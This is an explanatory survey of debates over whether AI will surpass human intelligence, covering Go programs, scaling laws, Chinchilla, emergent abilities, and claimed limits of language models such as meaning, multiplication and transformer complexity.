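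Most of these advantages multiply an ability the system already has. Walsh, adapting a remark by the writer Vernor Vinge, observed that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decently, though he admitted this was speculation. But a machine that was already as capable as a person and ran a hundred times faster could do almost two years of a person's thinking in a week.

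More copies don't automatically produce greater intelligence either. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players, and he won. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent, though an organisation of copies might achieve much more than its members.

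They also discuss some disadvantages of digital systems. Analogue computation, which uses continuous physical quantities instead of digits, might need less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines without this limit may never need to form such models. LLMs seem to pick up many human concepts from human writing, but it is unclear whether this is enough to make up for not having the limit themselves.

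### What happened in chess and Go

Board games are a useful test of whether progress slows at the human level, because people have measured human skill at them carefully. In chess, machines took thirty years to go from beating amateurs like Dreyfus in 1967 to beating the world champion in 1997. They kept improving, and for many years the best human players have had no realistic chance in a match against the leading programs.

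Go took longer. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. There are far more possible moves than in chess, and it is much harder to tell who is ahead. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. In January 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games.

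All these versions used human games or human knowledge of Go. Such data can hold a program back, because a system that only imitates experts has no reason to play better than they do. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which began with the rules and random moves. Its training repeated this cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
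2. The program uses these outputs to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations. The moves that the search favours are usually better than the network's own first choices.
3. The program plays both sides of a game in this way and records the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network guides the next search better, and the cycle starts again.

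After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the match with Lee. Its rating rose smoothly throughout training, with no sign of a barrier at human level. A larger network trained for about 40 days and 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It learned to predict those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training.

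AlphaGo Zero learned inefficiently by human standards. Someone who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000, and the program needed more than fifty times as many to reach its 100–0 win. It overtook people because it could play so fast. That depended on a computer being able to simulate Go perfectly, and on rules that always determine who has won. Work such as diplomacy can't be simulated and scored in this way.

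### How people still beat superhuman Go programs

In 2022 a group of researchers found a serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public. They trained another program, called an adversary, only to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. The adversary won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger in time to save its stones.

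*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the trick could work even when KataGo explored up to ten million continuations before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use the trick without computer help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing the problem. They judged each defence by training new adversaries against it:

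| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training | A new adversary won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply |
| The researchers trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence | A new adversary, trained with under 5% as much computing power, won 81% of games at a moderate search depth |
| The researchers built a program around a different type of neural network | Ring attacks still beat it |

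The two defences that trained KataGo against known attacks protected it from those attacks, but not from new variations on them. People can easily handle the variations once someone has explained the idea. So programs that would easily beat any professional in an ordinary game still mishandle at least one part of Go that amateurs can learn quickly.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If so, the weakness is a limit of the training method, and they think a substantially different design may produce a robust program. The result does not overturn the machines' victory over people at Go, since the adversary learned its strategy by playing an enormous number of games against KataGo. But it does show that a machine can be far better than people on average and much worse in particular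 situations. A forecast that machines will exceed human abilities could therefore come true on average long before it comes true in every situation.

### Diminishing returns

Walsh also expects machines to pass people, and his main objections concern what happens afterwards. He argues that AI research usually makes quick progress at first and then struggles, so a machine might improve itself forever without becoming much more intelligent. Chalmers considered the same possibility, with successive gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which compound to a total gain of no more than about 21%.

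Yampolskiy answered that diminishing returns can still add up to unlimited growth. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number, although each term is smaller than the last. He is right about the mathematics, but it helps his case less than he implies. If the gains are 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10% and so on, growth has no ceiling but is hopelessly slow:

| Gains in successive generations | Generations to double | Generations to reach a hundredfold |
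|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 8 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | about 620 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | never | never |

So the shape of the returns matters a great deal, and neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy has measured it. Yampolskiy also notes that a machine's discoveries might become more valuable as it improves, in which case the returns would not diminish. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that the growth an intelligence explosion requires is scientifically implausible, and that Chalmers has not overcome the case for scepticism. Thorstad is arguing against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which is far more than they need to pass people. Even in the bottom row of the table, a machine that started at the level of the best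 human expert would end up a fifth above it, on whatever scale we are using.

### Being intelligent and improving intelligence

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that doing a task well is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself, because human researchers were still designing the algorithms. Similarly, people can learn French or chess, but hardly anyone has found a way to become better at learning in general.

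Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligent machine would by definition outperform people in every field, including AI research, so it would improve its successors if improvement were possible. This is true but does not explain how a machine could become superintelligent. He conceded that Walsh's objection was probably the strongest of the six in the paper, since nobody knows whether such improvement is possible.

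Walsh's objection is strongest against a system that does one job unrelated to building AI, like speech recognition. It is weaker against a system that writes software, since AI systems are themselves software, and AI companies now report how much of their own research their systems do. Even if machines cannot improve themselves, human researchers can go on improving them, as they did from MacHack to AlphaGo.

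### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) uses examples from animals to support his claim that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is very poor at most other things. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but he does not think any one machine will do everything better. He relies on the engineering rule that nobody can optimise everything at once, just as a Swiss army knife does many jobs but none as well as the proper tool.

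This is a sensible rule for a device of fixed size and cost, but a bigger budget can improve a device in every respect. A modern phone takes better pictures than an early digital camera and is a better telephone than an early mobile. A general system can also pass a job to a specialized one, as when an LLM that plays chess badly runs a chess program.

Chalmers had anticipated the objection about dimensions and rewrote his argument without the word "intelligence", which he replaced with two abilities, G and H. A system with more G can build systems with more still. H is something that people care about, and it rises if G rises far enough. G might be skill at programming, and H a type of scientific reasoning. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, and the returns do not diminish, then G will explode and H will rise with it. The argument has to be made separately for each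 H, and it is more convincing for science than for, say, wisdom.

Kelly also asks what evidence there is that human intelligence is not already the maximum. For chess and Go, there was no good evidence until machines played them and showed that the best people were far below the maximum. The same may not be true of other abilities, but this is a reason not to assume that people have reached the maximum in any ability that nobody has tested. Physics also provides no reason to expect a ceiling at the human level.

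He makes a better argument against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking, because that requires experiments, and the cells in them take time to age. He says physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. That is probably too strong, since clever people sometimes find new things in old data. Human scientists also have to wait for cells to age, so the delay limits what a superintelligence could achieve but doesn't hold it to the human level.

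In his 2017 essay, Chollet also claims that intelligence has hard limits, and he argues that it depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. Most of what people can do comes from civilisation, including language, books and tools, so he concludes that an isolated machine could not make itself vastly more intelligent just by redesigning its own brain.

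Chollet is right that surroundings matter, but they do not fully determine ability. Psychologists raised chimpanzees in human homes, and the animals did not learn to talk. AI systems also do not have to start outside civilisation, since developers train LLMs on much of what people have written and let them use software that people have made. Chollet adds that science improves its own methods but progresses at a roughly steady rate, despite exponentially growing effort. If AI research follows the same pattern, that is a reason to expect machines to pass people gradually.

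### Tasks with a ceiling

People can play draughts, like noughts and crosses, about as well as it can be played. In 2007 researchers proved that draughts is also a draw if both players play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, had lost only a handful of serious games in some forty years. He could hardly have played better, so a superintelligence would not have had a much better record against him than a good program.

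In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggested, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that chance makes some error unavoidable in some important real-world tasks, and that people are already close to that minimum. They predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

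A common way of scoring forecasts, the Brier score, shows how this could happen. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so a lower score is better. If an event has probability p and someone forecasts q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term. For events with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, and one who says 60% does only slightly worse, averaging 0.22.

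But the chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone with more information could divide those 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with 45%. The best possible average would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15. A machine that reads far more than any team of people might therefore lower the minimum, at least where the extra information exists and is public. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on more information being able to remove very little of the remaining error.

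In 2026 an AI system won a Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting website Metaculus runs these tournaments on current events, and anyone can enter. The win is evidence that machines can compete with very good human forecasters, but it does not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Winning a single tournament depends partly on luck and does not require a meaningful margin. The Cups also mix geopolitics with other subjects, and most competitors are individuals rather than trained teams with tools. Repeated wins over such teams on geopolitical questions, by a clear margin, would refute the prediction.

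In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which had not yet been peer reviewed. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, a meaningful advantage over trained humans.

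It is less clear whether the people acted against their own interest. People usually lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the result with the debaters has little bearing on this part of the prediction. A donation does cost money, but many people are glad to give to a good cause and do not regret it afterwards. Persuading someone to hand over their savings to a swindler would be a much clearer case, but researchers cannot ethically test that with real losses. The exact prediction therefore still stands, but the reason for it now looks doubtful, because no machine could have raised nearly three times as much as professional canvassers if the canvassers had been close to the limit of persuasion.

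## Deep learning, scaling laws and the growth of investment, 2012–2022

The AI systems that were more persuasive than professional canvassers are neural networks. Most computer vision researchers did not take neural networks seriously until an image-recognition contest in 2012 changed their minds.

### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. From 2010 to 2017, researchers held an annual image-recognition contest that used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so each program could give five answers per picture and was marked wrong only if none of them matched the label.

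The winners of the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 used visual features that people had designed, and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, which *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3% when trained with some extra pictures and 16.4% with only the contest's own data, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the contest's organisers, calls 2012 a "turning point".

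AlexNet was the only deep learning entry that year, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). A year later the great majority of entrants used the same type of network. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%, so machines had passed people on this test by 2015. However, the test is an unusual one for people because its categories include over a hundred breeds of dog.

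The main ideas behind AlexNet were old. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, and its designers trained it with backpropagation, a method researchers had used since the 1980s. But they had more data and computing power than earlier researchers. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and training took five to six days on two graphics chips.

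In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun because it used neural networks. Most vision researchers assumed that training a network on labelled pictures would never be enough to solve image recognition. Many people had also concluded from the disappointments of the 1980s that deep networks were too difficult to train, mistaking a shortage of data and compute for a limit of the method.

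The Toronto group also predicted from its 2012 results that it could improve them "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics chips). This was mostly right, although later winners also had better designs.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. He wrote that this helped at first, but that progress then levelled off and general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. He identified two such methods, search and learning, and his examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would have preferred their own understanding to make the difference.

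The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity still played a part. Convolutional networks work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that such networks make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images". The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner needs some assumptions. But a general assumption, such as that a cat looks much the same anywhere in a photograph, has proved more useful than a programmer's description of a cat.

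Sutton's lesson is about which methods work best as computers get cheaper, not how capable those methods can become, so it only indirectly supports the claim that machines will surpass people.

### Compute and investment

After AlexNet, researchers used far more compute. The table gives rough figures for some well-known networks, from counting the operations needed for each training example and multiplying by the number of examples:

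| Year | Network | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | Images | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | Images | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2018 | BERT-Large | Text | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Text | 3 × 10²³ |
| 2022 | PaLM | Text | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

That is a five-million-fold increase in ten years, or nearly fivefold a year. These networks were not always the largest of their time. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. They estimate that the compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, and investment in computing hardware by a factor of 2.5. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies compute about 58-fold and the second about 9,500-fold. So most of the growth came from higher spending, and much less from better chips.

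Private investment in AI companies worldwide rose from about $5 billion in 2013 to $125 billion in 2021, then fell to $92 billion in 2022, according to the 2023 edition of Stanford University's AI Index. These figures are a good measure of investors' enthusiasm. They are a poor measure of research spending because they cover AI companies of all kinds, including makers of driverless cars, and leave out what large firms such as Google spent on their own research.

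Investment fell in 2022 for the first time in a decade. Progress continued that year, when Google announced PaLM and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a brief drop in investment is weak evidence about capabilities. Investment and compute have both grown enormously since.

### The first scaling laws

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Loss is measured in nats, and a loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

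*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how this loss depends on scale. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along smooth curves called power laws as compute grew more than a millionfold. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, provided that the model also had enough parameters and data. The network's shape had little effect. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

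"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

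In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that the advice from Kaplan and colleagues was wrong and that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of measurements taken halfway through long training runs. Training makes large adjustments to a network at first and small ones at the end, so a model measured halfway through a long run performs worse than one whose developers had planned a run of half the length.

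To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. In an earlier forecasting exercise, the average prediction for the best score in June 2023 was 63.4%, which Chinchilla exceeded more than a year early.

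### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

- L is the predicted loss, in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it at 1.69.
- A/N^0.34 is the extra loss from having a finite model, with A = 406.4.
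- B/D^0.28 is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, with B = 410.7.

The table works this out for Gopher, for Chinchilla, and for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Ten times Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| A/N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
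| B/D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Gopher's shortage of training text raised its loss by more than its larger size lowered it. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the model in the last column needs 100 times as much as Chinchilla. This extra compute halves the part of the loss above E, from about 0.25 to 0.12, and raises the typical probability given to the right token from about 14% to 16%. Another hundredfold increase would halve that part of the loss again. Returns on compute are predictable but steeply diminishing, at least when measured in nats.

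The constants themselves needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the published figures, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2085/D^0.3658

This gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the larger model. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents for publication had also made the fit worse. The correction supported the researchers' main conclusion, because the new constants imply that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did, whereas the old ones implied about 70.

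Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. Because small models are cheaper to run, developers have since trained them on far more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

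### Why E is not a ceiling on intelligence

No matter how large N and D become, the formula never gives a loss below E. E measures the unpredictability of the text, so it is not an intrinsic limit on machine intelligence. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E, because nobody, however intelligent, can be sure of the next word after "My sister's name is".

Such a predictor would also have to be far more capable than any person. Suppose a web page gives a very large number, followed by its prime factors. The factors are predictable in principle, because only one answer is right, but predicting them requires factoring the number. A model that reached E would have to do this whenever such a page came up, and also predict the next line of every correct proof. Getting close to E may well be impossible in practice, but a model that did so would not have levelled off at the human level.

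The value of E is also uncertain. In the refit it is 1.82, slightly higher than the loss of 1.81 that the original constants predict for the model ten times Chinchilla's size. The refit therefore implies that no model could reach that predicted loss, although both fits use much the same experiments. Both also extrapolate to unlimited scale, far beyond the models they were based on.

Kaplan and colleagues had found that two of their power laws contradicted each other at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats. They conjectured that this might be where transformers, the standard design for LLMs, reach their maximum performance, but warned that their numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. PaLM used nearly three times that amount of compute in 2022. Developers have since used more than a hundred times that amount, and their models have continued to improve.

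Finally, E applies only to predicting text. In Go, AlphaGo Zero beat a network that was better at predicting human moves. Developers now also train LLMs by rewarding them for solving problems, and E does not limit how well a model can solve them.

### Loss and particular abilities

A smooth fall in loss does not mean that every ability will improve smoothly. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 types of text in a standard collection, including scientific papers and legal opinions, but it did worse on 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects. In one of these, college mathematics, it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

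A model can gain a major ability while its average loss barely changes. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the model's probability of getting it right rises from 10% to 90%. The model has learned to add, but its average loss falls by only ln(9)/10,000, or about 0.0002 nats, which hardly anyone would notice. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might conceal changes of this kind.

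In 2022 Jason Wei of Google and colleagues listed many abilities that they called emergent, meaning that small models lacked them and larger ones had them. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic such as three-digit addition, and scores rose sharply only from about 13 billion parameters. If abilities can appear this suddenly, nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

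Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. On one large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰:

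| Accuracy on each token | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The values in the left-hand column could rise steadily as models grow, while a test that accepts only perfect answers would show almost no improvement and then a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit on arithmetic, the improvement looked gradual.

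They seem to be right about many of the examples, but the leaps still matter. Someone adding up an invoice needs every digit to be correct, so she cares about the all-or-nothing score. Their result suggests that forecasters could do better by tracking a finer measure and using it to work out when the all-or-nothing score should rise. OpenAI did something like this in 2023, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. This method works only for abilities that somebody has thought to measure, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people often discover what a system can do only after its release.

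### How spending became part of the argument

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a company can usually afford to train a very large model only once. This made training each large model risky until scaling laws let companies train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate the large model's loss before paying for it. Hoffmann and colleagues also say that developers built ever larger models after 2020 because they expected performance to improve.

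The scaling laws connected two premises of the forecasting argument. Forecasters expected capabilities to rise because spending would rise, and companies had a reason to spend more because they could predict a return. By 2024 Bengio and colleagues were citing technology companies' cash as evidence of future progress, writing that it was enough to scale up the latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

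This argument is reasonable, but it has two weaknesses. The predicted return is a lower loss, but companies are paying for useful abilities. The link between the two has held in past models, but no theorem guarantees that it will continue. Predictions that LLMs would stall have mostly been about this link.

The two premises are also less independent than they look. Investors who fund a larger model because they have seen the same curves as everyone else add no new evidence that the curves will continue. Their money makes progress more likely because it buys compute, but they might withdraw it if a very expensive model disappointed them, as funders of AI did in the 1970s and 1980s. The spending can also be less efficient than it appears. For example, developers followed the mistaken advice of 2020 for two years and built models several times larger than their budgets justified.

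## Claimed limits of language models and what became of them, 2020–2026

On some accounts, a model can become very good at predicting text without understanding any of it. In July 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model could never learn to understand text from text alone. Over the next six years other critics named other things LLMs would not be able to do, and a few supported their claims with theorems. Nearly all these claims concern the limits of a particular method rather than of machine intelligence in general.

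### Form without meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. It represents this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate by it. Understanding e means recovering i. An LLM's training text contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on such text cannot learn the relation, however much text is used.

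Bender and Koller illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands, who type messages to each other through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk easily, but when a bear chases the other islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are. They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

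Searle assumed that his Chinese room gave perfect answers, but Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. Their claim is therefore easier to check, and it has not held up well. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that such problems were beyond any pure language model. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition after seeing some worked examples. Today's LLMs also give sensible advice on fending off a bear, another of the paper's examples.

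There is some evidence about how a network might learn more than form. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on games of Othello, written as lists of moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. The researchers could read the state of nearly every square from the numbers inside the network. When they edited those numbers to represent a different position, the network chose moves that were legal in the new position. Othello is a favourable case because the moves determine the board completely, whereas a conversation about coconuts gives much less information about them.

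One can still hold that LLMs do not understand if one accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. But they define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and developers now also train models on pictures and on whether the programs the models write work. Their prediction about behaviour failed, and that is the part of their argument that matters to a forecast.

### Marcus's wall

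AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) credits several of the arguments it lists to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had been criticising deep learning for years. He held that deep learning needs too much data, handles the nested structure of language poorly, and learns statistical patterns when it should learn abstract rules.

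In March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts the next word, not how well it comprehends, and that they are observations that may stop holding. He proposed combining neural networks with older symbolic methods. He did not claim that machines could never match people.

His point about scaling laws was sound, but ChatGPT appeared eight months later and LLMs kept improving. The case that progress was stalling was stronger in early 2025. Carlini (2025) observed in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, although OpenAI had built it on a much larger scale. By then, however, developers had found another way to improve their models. They used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1 and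 o3, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

Marcus has a claim to partial vindication, because many LLMs now use symbolic tools such as calculators, code interpreters and proof checkers. In July 2025 he wrote that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" the hybrid approach. That seems half right, since a neural network selects when to use the tools, and scaling up neural networks made it good at this. In September 2026, the newspaper Expansión reported that Marcus disputed that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI.

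### Multiplication

Long multiplication is a good test of whether a model has learned a rule, because anyone who has learned it for three-digit numbers can apply it to four-digit ones. In early 2023 Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tried it on the leading models. The table combines their figures with those that Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports from the same experiments:

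| Digits | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | GPT-4 | 59% |
| 3 × 3 | ChatGPT | 55% |
| 4 × 4 | GPT-4 | 4% |
| 4 × 3 | GPT-3, after extra training on smaller problems | 2% |

After extra training on 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on. Including every step of the working in the training data did not help it with larger problems, nor did training it for much longer, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

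Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns. The models often got the last digit of a product right in answers that were otherwise wrong. That digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without multiplying the rest. The models also did better on problems whose intermediate calculations had appeared in the training data.

Dziri and colleagues added a mathematical argument. If a model makes an error at each step with probability ε, independently of the other steps, and never recovers, the chance of finishing n steps without a mistake is

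(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1%, the chance of making no errors is 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000. They also proved more careful versions that allow for reaching a correct answer by chance after an error, and suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on long problems. The formula is correct, but it applies to anything that makes mistakes and does not check its work, including a person.

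Later experiments suggest that the fault was mostly in the training. Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and their collaborators trained small transformers on four-digit multiplication. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with 2 to 12 layers all scored under 1% with standard training, but a two-layer model that was also trained to keep track of running sums scored 99%. Their paper, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), attributes the failure to standard training, which does not encourage a model to connect digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to writing numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, a network with 321 parameters is enough.

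Large commercial models have also improved at multiplication. Yuntian Deng told the University of Waterloo that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while o1 struggled only beyond nine digits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, and every model failed at fifteen.

The improvement takes a lot of computation. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading LLMs on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens of reasoning for a single hard calculation, and did very badly on multiplication without that reasoning. Even these results may overstate what the models can do unaided, because nobody outside the companies can be sure that a commercial model is not using a calculator.

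Small models are still poor at multiplication when they have to answer immediately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) limited five of them to ten tokens per answer. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B scored 26.5% and Google's Gemma 4 E2B scored 2.6%. Qwen's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Most people would probably do worse if asked to multiply 417 by 683 without paper.

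### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. This makes training fast, but it also means the model takes no more consecutive steps on a long question than on a short one.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out the consequences. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, assume that for an input of n tokens, the numbers inside the network have roughly log n digits. In outline, the proof goes like this:

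1. Consider circuits made of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. Such a circuit can multiply or divide two of these numbers, or add up n of them, in a fixed number of consecutive steps.
2. One layer of a transformer does nothing except operations like these, so a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce it.
3. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce the whole thing, however long the input.

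TC⁰ is the small class of problems that such circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that transformers can solve only problems in this class, even with far more precise numbers than any practical model uses.

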